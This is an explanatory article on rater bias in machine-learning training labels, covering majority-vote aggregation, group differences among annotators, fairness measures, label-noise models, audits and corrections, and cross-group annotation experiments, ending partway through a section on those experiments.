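# Rater bias in machine-learning training data: detecting group differences among annotators and their effect on fairness

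## How human ratings become training labels, and what a rater-group effect is

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. To build a filter for toxic comments, for example, a company collects comments, pays people to mark each one as toxic or not, and trains a program to reproduce the marks. A person who does the marking is a rater (researchers also write "annotator" or "labeler"). An item is anything a rater marks, such as a comment, a photograph or a job application. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Raters often disagree, and sometimes they disagree by social group, so that women and men, or older and younger people, apply a label such as "toxic" to the same items at different rates. Research on rater bias tries to detect these differences and work out how they affect the classifier and the people it is used on.

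### From three opinions to one label

Three raters read a hypothetical comment under a video, "A woman who travels alone is asking for trouble." Two mark it sexist and one does not. Ratings are usually combined by majority vote, so the comment enters the training data with the label "sexist", as if all three had agreed. During training, the classifier estimates the probability that the comment is sexist, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier to bring that estimate closer to the label, so the dissenting rater's opinion has no influence on the classifier. After training on thousands of comments, the classifier can label ones that no rater has seen.

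Developers also use the majority vote to test a classifier. They hold back some labelled comments and count how often the classifier matches the majority label. If it calls the travel comment harmless, that counts as an error, although one rater in three thought the same. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied this in *What Majority Labels Hide*, using 6,731 comments from YouTube in three Arabic dialects (Egyptian, Moroccan and Saudi), with labels from three native speakers for every comment. The models they tested made more errors on comments where the raters disagreed. Presumably some of those errors just match the outvoted rater's label, and others happen because split comments are hard to classify.

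Alternatives to majority labels require disaggregated labels, meaning data that keep each rater's own label. A developer can then train on the share of votes (the travel comment becomes "two-thirds sexist", a soft label) or give the classifier a separate output for each rater. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers on soft labels, the score against majority labels hardly changed. The predictions moved closer to the raters' votes on split comments and further from them on unanimous ones. Classifiers trained with either method did not reliably identify which comments would split the raters. Keeping each rater's label therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it is necessary for finding out who was outvoted.

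### Who rates, and who is rated

A rater group is a set of raters who share an attribute, such as gender, age band or first language. A target group is the social group that an item concerns, or the group that the person being judged belongs to. The target group of the travel comment is women, whoever rates it. Because "women" can name either kind of group, it is easy to confuse "women rate more strictly" with "comments about women get stricter ratings", though either claim can be true without the other.

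Severity is a rater's general tendency to give high or low labels, whatever the item. The term comes from research on examinations, where Eckes and Jin (2021) describe it as scoring consistently too low or too high compared with other raters or a benchmark. Its direction can be confusing, because a severe examiner gives low marks, whereas a strict rater of comments labels more of them toxic. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses a statistical model of hate-speech ratings in which a rater with higher severity is *less* likely to call a comment hateful.

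Suppose women and men rate the same 200 comments, 100 about women and 100 about men. The figures are invented and show the share of comments that each rater group marks toxic.

| | About women | About men | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: women raters | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Version 1: men raters | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Version 2: women raters | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Version 2: men raters | 30% | 30% | 30% |

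In version 1, women are ten percentage points stricter than men whatever the comment is about. This is a group main effect, a difference in average severity between rater groups. In version 2, the averages are identical, so the main effect is zero, but women are ten points stricter on comments about women and men are ten points stricter on comments about men. This is a rater-target interaction, which means that the difference between the rater groups depends on the target. Its size is the difference between the two gaps, 10 − (−10) = 20 points. Someone who compared only the right-hand column for version 2 would wrongly conclude that women and men rate alike.

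Version 1 also has a gap between its columns, because both rater groups mark comments about women more often. This gap doesn't measure how women and men differ as raters, and it may exist because the comments about women are nastier.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Many statistical models use odds (the chance of a "toxic" label divided by the chance of the other one) instead of percentage points. A ten-point rise from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 1.56, but one from 20% to 30% multiplies them by about 1.71. Version 1 therefore has no interaction in percentage points and a small one in odds. Version 2 has an interaction on either scale because the gap changes direction.

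Real main effects are easy to find. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared pairs of rater groups on Wikipedia comments that both groups had labelled. Native speakers of English marked 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%; women marked 16.4% and men 12.1%. These rates pool comments on every subject, so they can't show whether the difference between groups depends on the subject, which would be an interaction.

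Testing researchers have looked for interactions for decades, under the name differential rater functioning: a rater's severity changes with the group under assessment. Eckes, in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, checked whether examiners for a German language test shifted with the examinee's gender, separately from the question of how severe each examiner was overall. (Overall severity differed strongly.)

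Either kind of effect can pass into the training label, which then depends on the make-up of the panel. Bazaid and Zubiaga had two men and one woman for each dialect. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men would call a comment sexist, raters vote independently, and the majority sets the label. On a panel of two men and one woman, both men call it sexist with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Exactly one man does with probability 0.48, and the woman's vote then decides. The chance of a "sexist" label is 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.8, or about 54%. With two women and one man, it is about 77%. The difference comes entirely from the make-up of the panel, which the final label does not record.

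All of this concerns group averages. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against the ecological fallacy, which here means inferring how an individual labels from the group's average. Even in version 1, many women may be more lenient than the average man.

### Measures of fairness

The common fairness measures compare target groups. Rater groups appear nowhere in them. Write Y for an item's correct label, Ŷ for the classifier's decision, and A for the target group, with 1 meaning "yes" for both Y and Ŷ. The true positive rate is the share of items with Y = 1 to which the classifier also gives a 1. The false positive rate is the share of items with Y = 0 to which it gives a 1 anyway. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out these conditions:

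- Demographic parity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Each target group gets positive decisions at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). Each target group has the same true positive rate.
- Equalized odds: the same equation for Y = 1 and also for Y = 0, so that the false positive rates match too.

If 40 of 100 comments about women and 20 of 100 comments about men are toxic, a perfect classifier flags 40 and 20. It satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object to parity partly because it rules out such a classifier. They also object that a lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. If a classifier instead catches every toxic comment but also flags 6 of the 60 harmless comments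 about women (10%) and 16 of the 80 harmless comments about men (20%), it satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalized odds.

Equal opportunity suits loans better than comment filters. Hardt and colleagues think of the positive outcome as one people want, such as repaying a loan and so deserving one. A filter's positive decision may be to delete a comment, and someone whose harmless comment is deleted will care about the false positive rate.

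Equal opportunity and equalized odds both require a true label, Y. When labels come from raters, Y is usually the majority vote, so a "true positive" is a positive decision that matches the view of most of the people who happened to rate that item.

### What "bias" can mean

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat bias as deviation from a standard and note that something can be biased by one standard but not by another. Researchers who study raters use at least three standards, and often call deviation from any of them "bias".

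Sometimes the standard for judging bias is the correct answer. If a biopsy later settles whether a scan showed a tumour, a rater who keeps missing tumours is biased in this sense. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, quotes a definition of this type: "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth".

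Raters can also be compared with the average rater. This comparison requires only other raters' labels, not the correct ones, so it is easy to compute and is often used in place of a comparison with the correct answer. Liu and colleagues define a rater's bias by how often the rater correctly labels truly toxic and truly harmless comments. They have no true labels, so they use the majority vote instead, and their estimate therefore measures how much a rater differs from the other raters. A group that supplies most of the raters will tend to agree with the majority, and will look accurate partly for that reason.

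Bias can also mean unjust treatment of a group. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) distinguish direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse because of a characteristic such as age or disability, from indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A rater who marks down older job applicants is biased in this sense even if every other rater does the same.

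In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) make a good case for distinguishing bias as deviation from the average rating from bias as prejudice. A rater who belongs to the community that a comment concerns may know context that the other raters lack. If her label is far from the mean, she is biased in the first sense but not necessarily prejudiced, and the mean label may be the prejudiced one. Fleisig and colleagues argue that when practitioners confuse the two senses, all disagreement starts to look like a defect.

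Sachdeva and colleagues use "sensitivity" instead of "bias" to describe a rater's higher likelihood of assigning a particular label than the rest of the rater pool. They grant that a rater's persistent distance from the average could count as statistical bias. But "bias" also has a social meaning, and it implies that the rater has strayed from a correct answer, which they think does not exist for hate speech. They admit that "sensitivity" has connotations of its own, as in "overly sensitive". They also don't think all sensitivity is warranted, and they reject the kind that favours white supremacy, so the change of term doesn't settle whether a particular rater's sensitivity is morally justified.

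### Error or perspective

Suppose a rater-group effect turns up in a dataset. One camp sees it as error. For Liu and colleagues each comment has a true label, raters approximate it, and group bias produces "defective annotations". The sensible thing is to estimate how each group errs and work back to the truth. Group membership helps here, because a rater with only a few labels gives little evidence about his own habits and his group can fill the gap. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write this view as a sum on an underlying scale:

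label = μ(item) + β(item) + ρ(rater) + noise

Here μ is the truth about the item, which does not vary with the rater, β is the item's difficulty, and ρ is the rater's stable tendency. Some disagreement is surely error. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters gave inconsistent responses around a quarter of the time across four language tasks, and differences in perspective are unlikely to explain all of that inconsistency.

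The other camp holds that for many tasks no single label lies behind the votes. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons: the task may be underspecified, or reasonable people who understand it perfectly may still differ. They count lived experience as a form of expertise. On this view majority vote throws away the opinions of smaller groups, and they cite evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white raters. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, the truth acquires a rater of its own:

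μ(rater, item) = μ(item) + δ(rater, item)

The new term δ is a stable difference in how that rater interprets that item. The model still includes difficulty, rater tendency and noise, since a person with a considered view can misread a comment or click the wrong button. Both readings can therefore be partly right about the same dataset, and Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test of which fits better.

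Keeping every perspective makes quality control harder. Developers have long used agreement between raters to catch spammers and careless workers, and Fleisig and colleagues concede that this check stops working once disagreement counts as information. People who want to keep disagreement also have to decide whose to keep. Bazaid and Zubiaga preserve every individual label, but after some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest in a pilot round, they restricted eligibility to people who were born in the target country, live there and hold its nationality. That restriction is reasonable if the aim is to record how each dialect community judges sexism, but it still determines in advance which differences count as perspective.

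In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that the instructions given to raters should depend on what the data is for. A researcher who wants to survey beliefs should encourage raters to use their own judgement, and their disagreement is then part of the finding. A platform that wants to enforce its content policy should write the policy down in detail and treat departures from it as mistakes by the raters or gaps in the guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Raters who were asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. This large difference shows that people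 can apply a common rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is right.

The remaining 20 raters judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", with only a short definition to guide them. Their kappa was 0.15. Raters who are told there are criteria but not given them in detail seem to rely on their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues think most language datasets had similarly left raters' subjectivity unaddressed, so their labels neither properly survey people's beliefs nor apply a single standard.

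## What biased labels do to a classifier and to a fairness audit: theory and simulation

Most mathematical work on biased labels assumes that each item has a correct label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. This assumption is debatable for toxic comments, but it lets researchers calculate how wrong labels affect a classifier trained on them and an audit (a check of a classifier's error rates in each target group).

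### The noise model

Keep Y for an item's correct label, Ŷ for the classifier's decision and A for the target group, and write Ỹ for the label that the raters gave. Two flip rates describe the raters' errors on items about target group a:

- miss rate: m = Pr(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)
- false-alarm rate: f = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

Label bias is labelling error whose rate or direction differs between target groups. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) let both error rates, m and f, differ between target groups. They require m + f to be less than 1, because raters with a higher total would be worse than a coin toss.

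This model doesn't include rater groups, but they are easy to add. If one person rates each comment, the error rate for a target group is the average of the rater groups' error rates, weighted by the share of comments each group rates. Suppose women miss 10% of the toxic comments about women, men miss 50%, and men do three-quarters of the rating. The miss rate for toxic comments about women is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%.

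### An audit against the raters' labels

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments about women, 500 are truly toxic and 500 are harmless. A classifier flags 400 of the toxic ones and 50 of the harmless ones, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. The raters miss 40% of the toxic comments and never mark a harmless one as toxic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
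| Toxic, labelled toxic | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Toxic, labelled harmless | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 50 | 450 | 500 |

An auditor who has only the raters' labels can't tell the second row from the third. Of the 300 comments labelled toxic, the classifier flagged 240, so the measured true positive rate is still 80%. Of the 700 labelled harmless, it flagged 160 + 50 = 210, so the false positive rate appears to be 30%, three times its real value.

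Suppose the classifier performs exactly as well on comments about men, and the labels of those comments contain no errors. Because the raters overlooked some abuse of women, the audit counts correct flags on those comments as false positives. The auditor will find that equal opportunity holds but equalized odds does not, and will report that the filter flags too many harmless comments about women. The obvious remedy is to flag fewer comments about women, which would let more real abuse through.

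Demographic parity isn't affected by this problem because it doesn't use labels. The classifier flags 45% of the comments regardless of what the raters thought. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is really 89% (400 out of 450) but appears to be 53% when calculated from the raters' labels.

### When raters and classifier miss the same comments

In the table, the classifier flagged 80% of the toxic comments that the raters missed, just as it flagged 80% of those they caught. This follows from an assumption, that flips are independent of the prediction given the true label (and the target group):

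Pr(Ỹ | Y, Ŷ, A) = Pr(Ỹ | Y, A)

The assumption that raters and the classifier make errors independently is often implausible. Tired raters may miss sarcastic abuse, and a classifier trained on their labels may miss it too. Suppose the raters miss 200 toxic comments, including all 100 that the classifier misses. The classifier's apparent true positive rate is then 100% and its apparent false positive rate is 21%. If the raters had instead missed 200 toxic comments that the same classifier flagged, the rates would be 67% and 36%.

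An auditor has to reason in the other direction, from the apparent rates to the true ones. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive limits that hold without the independence assumption. Say the auditor somehow knows that 200 toxic comments are hiding among those labelled harmless, and let s be the share of them that the classifier flagged. Then:

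- true positive rate = (240 + 200s) / 500
- false positive rate = (210 − 200s) / 500

If independence holds, s = 0.8, which gives the correct true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 10%. Without independence, s could be anything from 0 to 1. Over that range, the true positive rate rises from 48% to 88% and the false positive rate falls from 42% to 2%. At s = 0, the classifier is barely better than chance. Fogliato and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely, because the hidden cases in their simulations were scattered across high and low scores, but the audit data can't rule them out.

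### How much bias would overturn a verdict

Usually nobody knows how many labels are wrong, so a sensitivity analysis varies the assumed number to find the point where the audit's conclusion changes. In the example, the audit found a higher false positive rate for comments about women (30% against 10%). If flips are independent of the prediction, 200 hidden toxic comments would close that gap. If the classifier had flagged every hidden one, 156 would be enough. If it had flagged none of them, no number would close the gap, and the real gap would be larger than the apparent one. Someone then has to judge whether 156 wrong labels in 1,000 is believable.

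Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its labels are rearrests rather than raters' opinions, but police can miss an offence much as a rater can miss a toxic comment. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for black defendants. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues asked how both findings would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that police arrest no innocent people and catch every black defendant who reoffends, which they admit is implausible.

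If 12% of white defendants were uncaught reoffenders, the two groups would have equal rates of reoffending, but the disparities in error rates would grow for most ways of distributing the uncaught people across scores. Calibration could fail if only 4% were uncaught reoffenders, provided they had particular scores, and at 7% it could fail whatever their scores. In another version of the test, 20 uncaught people were enough to make calibration fail if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10.

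The same analysis can show that label bias might explain a tool's apparent unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that clearly failed the calibration test, but it would pass if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this kind of analysis. The user draws a causal diagram of what influences the true label, the recorded label and the prediction, and caps the share of wrong labels. A program then finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure among the models that fit both the diagram and the data. On COMPAS, it reproduced the limits that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand. Fawkes and colleagues then deleted the arrow from a defendant's characteristics to the recording error, which amounts to assuming that flips are independent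 of the prediction given the true label. This narrowed the range for the false positive rate and shrank the range for the true positive rate to a single number, as in the worked example. They warn that such an assumption, when unrealistic, gives a false sense of security, and recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first.

On 14 standard fairness datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found demographic parity the most robust measure and predictive parity (equal precision in each target group) among the most fragile. Demographic parity is robust to wrong labels because it doesn't use labels, which also means it can't show whether any decision was correct. Equalized odds did poorly on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. With up to 5% of labels wrong and up to 5% of the population missing from the data, a classifier trained to satisfy equalized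 odds could in the worst case violate it by the maximum possible amount. That case may be very unlikely, but an auditor who wants to report a less pessimistic figure has to defend a further assumption about where the errors fall.

### Training on flipped labels

Unlike an audit, training on biased labels changes the classifier itself. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this change in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. In seven datasets, they flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and withheld group membership from the classifiers. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups for five of the datasets, averaged over ten runs.

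| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | 100% flipped | How well other features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (women) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| NIH chest X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Crime (communities not classed as white) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS (African-Americans) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
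| Folktables employment (non-white people) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

On the Adult dataset, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels more than doubled the gap. On COMPAS and Folktables, no change was statistically significant, even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was flipped.

The last column probably explains the difference. It gives the performance of a second classifier that predicts a person's group from the other features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features that reveal the group are known as proxies. With strong proxies, a classifier can learn to give one group fewer positive decisions. With weak ones, the flips affect both groups. The true positive rate fell in both groups on Folktables, so a small gap there doesn't mean that the flips were harmless. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features one at a time,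 the effect of flips on the gap shrank, which supports this explanation.

Ceccon and colleagues also compared wrong labels with missing data. Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether widened the gap significantly only on Adult when the groups were women and men (from 0.08 to 0.21) and on the X-rays (from 0.01 to 0.06). Wrong labels therefore look like the more serious problem, at least on these datasets. They suggest that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, the group may be better off left out of the training data. The evidence for this is thin, because omission narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons but only once by more than the standard deviation across runs.

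### Can a fairness constraint undo the damage?

Ceccon and colleagues trained their classifiers for accuracy alone. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that adding a fairness constraint can sometimes completely undo the harm that biased labels do to a classifier.

Blum and Stangl model two groups, the first of which has correct labels. In the second, raters label each truly positive item negative with probability m, but never label a truly negative item positive. Some of the second group's items may also be missing from the data, with different rates for positives and negatives. The aim is to find the classifier with the fewest errors against the true labels. Even this classifier errs on a share η of items, because the features don't fully determine the true label. Blum and Stangl assume that η is the same in both groups, that these errors occur at random, and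 that the best classifier gives positive decisions to the same share of each group. These assumptions imply that the groups have equal true rates of positive items.

Suppose η is 20% and the best classifier flags half of the comments about each gender. Of the comments about women it flags, 80% are toxic. If raters miss 40% of toxic comments about women, only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the flagged ones are labelled "toxic". Because this is less than half, a classifier judged only on matching the labels does better by flagging no comments about women, which leaves women with no protection. Its output differs from the labels on 30% of comments about women, compared with 32% for the best classifier.

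Now require equal opportunity, measured with the raters' labels. The best classifier still qualifies, because one-sided flips leave its apparent true positive rate unchanged, as they did in the audit. Flagging nothing about women no longer qualifies unless the classifier also flags nothing about men. That would be costly, since it would raise the disagreement on comments about men from 20% to 50%. If each gender is the subject of half the comments, the best classifier disagrees with the labels on 26% of all comments and the classifier that flags nothing on 40%. Blum and Stangl prove that the best classifier beats every other one that meets the constraint, given unlimited data and two inequalities. When no items are missing, these reduce to one condition, in which r is the second group's share of the data:

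r × m < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η))

With η at 20%, the right-hand side is 0.375, so without the constraint, comments about women lose all protection once the miss rate passes 37.5%. The constraint raises that limit to 75% if half the comments are about women. If 37.5% or fewer are about women, the constraint makes any miss rate below 100% tolerable.

Equalized odds does not work here. It also compares false positive rates, and wrong labels inflate the best classifier's apparent false positive rate in the second group, so the constraint rules out the very classifier it should find. (If the only problem is missing positives, equalized odds does work.)

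Demographic parity fails when positive items are missing. Suppose the best classifier is perfect, half of each group is truly positive, and half of the second group's positives never reach the data. The classifier then gives positive decisions to one-half of the first group and one-third of the second group's remaining items, which violates parity.

Label flips alone don't change which items are in the data, so this obstacle shouldn't arise. Blum and Stangl still write that parity has similar limitations under flips, which seems too pessimistic. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives exact conditions for parity, which reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity when no items are missing. If some items are missing, the two papers are hard to reconcile, because the newer conditions imply that parity would succeed in Blum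 and Stangl's counterexample.

Sharma and Deshpande extend the original theorem. They show that the conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient, and they let the best classifier's error rate vary from item to item, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one-half. They also prove weaker versions for arbitrary data. In one, the classifier may abstain from uncertain cases, with a penalty for each abstention, and training under equal opportunity recovers its decisions on the cases it does judge. In another, the developer must choose from a limited family of classifiers, and the best one must remain the best when the label probabilities are distorted by up to ε. When no examples are missing from the data, this guarantee requires r × m ≤ ε. If a fifth of the comments are about women and ε is 0.05, raters may miss at most 25% of the toxic comments about women, so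 this version tolerates much less bias than the original. Sharma and Deshpande also consider recurring bias, where flips accumulate, so a 10% miss rate in each of five rounds amounts to 41%.

The theorem depends heavily on the true rates being equal. If η stays at 20% but the best classifier flags half of the comments about men and only a fifth of those about women, its true positive rates are 80% and 50%, respectively. Equal opportunity would then exclude this classifier even if every label were correct.

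Errors in only one group's labels matter as much. Wang and colleagues consider two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other's labels have equal, non-zero miss and false-alarm rates. Some of the noisy group's "toxic" labels belong to harmless comments, which pulls its apparent true positive rate down towards its false positive rate. A classifier that treats the groups alike can meet equal opportunity on these labels only by flagging toxic and harmless comments equally often, which makes it useless. They tested this on the Adult dataset by flipping 30% of women's labels in both directions. Requiring equal true positive rates raised the false positive rate for men from 47% to 84% and cut accuracy on men from 80% to 73%, even though the men's labels had not been changed.

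### Correcting for the flips

Wang and colleagues offer two ways of correcting the training itself, and both need some estimate of the flip rates. The first, a surrogate loss, changes the penalties that the classifier receives during training so that they are right on average. Write L(1) for the ordinary penalty if the true label is 1, and L(0) for the penalty if it is 0. The new penalties are:

- for an item labelled 1: [(1 − f) L(1) − m L(0)] / (1 − m − f)
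- for an item labelled 0: [(1 − m) L(0) − f L(1)] / (1 − m − f)

Suppose m = 0.4 and f = 0, and the ordinary penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a comment labelled toxic, the penalty becomes 1.67 if the classifier misses it and −0.67 if the classifier flags it. The penalties for comments labelled harmless don't change. A truly toxic comment is labelled toxic 60% of the time, so the average penalty for flagging it is 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1 = 0, and the average for missing it is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1. Correct labels would have given the same penalties.

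The second method is group-weighted peer loss. It subtracts a second penalty from each item's ordinary penalty. The second penalty compares the classifier's decision on a random item with the label of a different random item from the same group. Subtracting it removes the reward for merely matching how common each label is. Wrong labels multiply what is left by 1 − m − f, so the method divides by that factor (0.6 in the example) to keep a group with noisy labels from counting for less. It needs only this one number for each group instead of two flip rates, but if positive and negative items aren't equally common, the developer must also choose a weight for the second penalty.

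Wang and colleagues correct the fairness constraint too, and here their derivation goes wrong. They assume that the prediction is independent of the true label once the raters' label is known. That would hold for a classifier that had simply memorised the raters' labels, but a useful classifier picks up real signs of toxicity that the raters overlooked. On the audit example, their formula gives a true positive rate of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% and a false positive rate of 30%, when the right answers are 80% and 10%. Sharma and Deshpande have the relation the right way round, with each apparent rate as a mixture of the true ones:

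apparent TPR = Pr(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1) × TPR + Pr(Y = 0 | Ỹ = 1) × FPR

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and a matching equation holds for the apparent FPR. Correcting the apparent rates requires solving these equations for the actual TPR and FPR.

The methods still did fairly well in simulations with clean test labels. On Adult, with flip rates between 15% and 55%, a classifier trained under equalized odds without correction had an accuracy of 76.1% and a gap between women and men of 8.4 percentage points, measured as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. With known flip rates, the surrogate loss reduced the gap to 1.5 points and raised accuracy to 81.2%; peer loss gave a gap of 1.2 points and an accuracy of 77.0%. When the flip rates had to be estimated from the noisy data, the gaps stayed below 2 points but the gain in accuracy disappeared. On a small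 dataset of German loan applicants, the surrogate loss widened the gap from 2.7 points to 11.8. Since the corrected runs changed both the penalties and the constraint, they don't show whether the faulty constraint helped.

A developer can also try to repair the labels before training. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, injected group-dependent errors into standard datasets and compared six repair methods. A method that combines clustering with two different classifiers gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, while one that uses only clustering reduced discrimination most but lost accuracy. Such methods look for labels that don't fit the pattern in the data, which is risky when biased labels create that pattern. One of the six replaces each label with the majority vote of several models trained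 on the same labels. In the example where 48% of the relevant comments were labeled "toxic", those models could well vote "harmless" for every comment about women and erase the remaining correct labels.

### What a gap in the labels cannot show

These corrections all rely on flip rates or on an assumption that takes their place, and a gap in label rates does not reveal them. Write π for the true share of toxic comments about a target group. The share that raters mark toxic is:

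Pr(Ỹ = 1 | A = a) = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

The left-hand side is one known number, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. Suppose raters mark 50% of comments about men and 30% of comments about women as toxic. The 30% figure could arise if half of the comments about women are toxic and raters miss 40% of those, if 40% are toxic and raters miss a quarter of them, or if 30% are toxic and raters are always right.

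Blum and Stangl can choose between these only because they assume equal true rates. On that assumption, the miss rate must be 1 − 30/50 = 40%. Under the same assumption, they show that a developer can recover the best classifier by giving each "toxic" label on a comment about women 2.33 times its normal weight, which restores the balance between the groups. If comments about women really are toxic less often, the same calculation mistakes that difference for rater bias, and the reweighting biases the training data.

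More detailed data help only with more assumptions. Fogliato and colleagues used two standard methods to estimate what share of reoffenders in the COMPAS data escape arrest. The first assumes that a person's recorded characteristics determine with certainty whether he reoffends. With one learning method, it gave 55% for white defendants and 44% for black defendants. The second assumes only that some people are certain to reoffend, and it gave 13% for white defendants and 7% for black defendants. They considered neither estimate very reliable, because the assumptions are unlikely to hold and the underlying models predicted poorly.

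Ceccon and colleagues face the same difficulty with their Data Bias Profile, a short summary of a dataset's likely biases. To detect label bias, they measure how much better a classifier separates positive from negative items in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. When they flipped labels, this gap grew in nearly all of their datasets, though barely on COMPAS. But the gap could also arise because one group's outcomes are harder to predict, and they concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

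Outside evidence can sometimes show whether a gap between groups reflects biased labels or a real difference. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Unequal enforcement therefore explains the gap in arrests much better than unequal offending does. Audits of human judgements often have no such independent measure.

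When women and men rate the same comments, a difference between their labels can't come from the comments, but it still doesn't show which group is right. In the earlier example, women miss 10% of toxic comments about women and men miss 50%. If half of the comments are toxic, women mark 45% of all the comments as toxic and men mark 25%. Suppose the women also mark every comment that the men mark. The same labels could then arise if only 25% of the comments were toxic, the men were right every time, and the women wrongly marked 20 of every 75 harmless comments.

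Adding raters would only make the 45% and 25% estimates more precise. Models that estimate error rates from several raters per item rely on their own assumptions about how people err. If a written policy defines toxicity, a careful reading of the disputed comments may show which group applied it correctly. Without a policy, the two groups may disagree about what "toxic" means, in which case neither has a miss rate to estimate.

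## Experiments that give the same items to different groups of raters

If a platform sends comments about women mainly to female raters, researchers can't tell from the labels whether the raters are strict or the comments are nasty. To separate these explanations, researchers give every rater group the same items.

Even when groups rate the same items, a difference between them may not come from the attribute that defines them. Researchers can randomly assign comments and instructions to raters, but not race or country of residence. If the women in a sample are younger than the men, for example, a gap between their ratings could be due to age. A group difference on shared items is therefore an association. Randomly assigning instructions, however, makes the groups that get each version similar on average, so if their labels differ by more than chance would explain, the instructions caused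 the difference.

### Raters from inside and outside a target group

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, which produced 382,500 ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were a general sample.

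The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label divided by the other pool's odds. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ pool | Control compared with African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
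| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool marks 20% of comments as toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 means the control pool marks 19.3%. Even the statistically significant differences may be less certain than they look. The analysis included rater and comment IDs but apparently didn't give each rater a separate baseline. If so, it treated hundreds of ratings by one strict person as independent evidence, which makes the margins of error too narrow.

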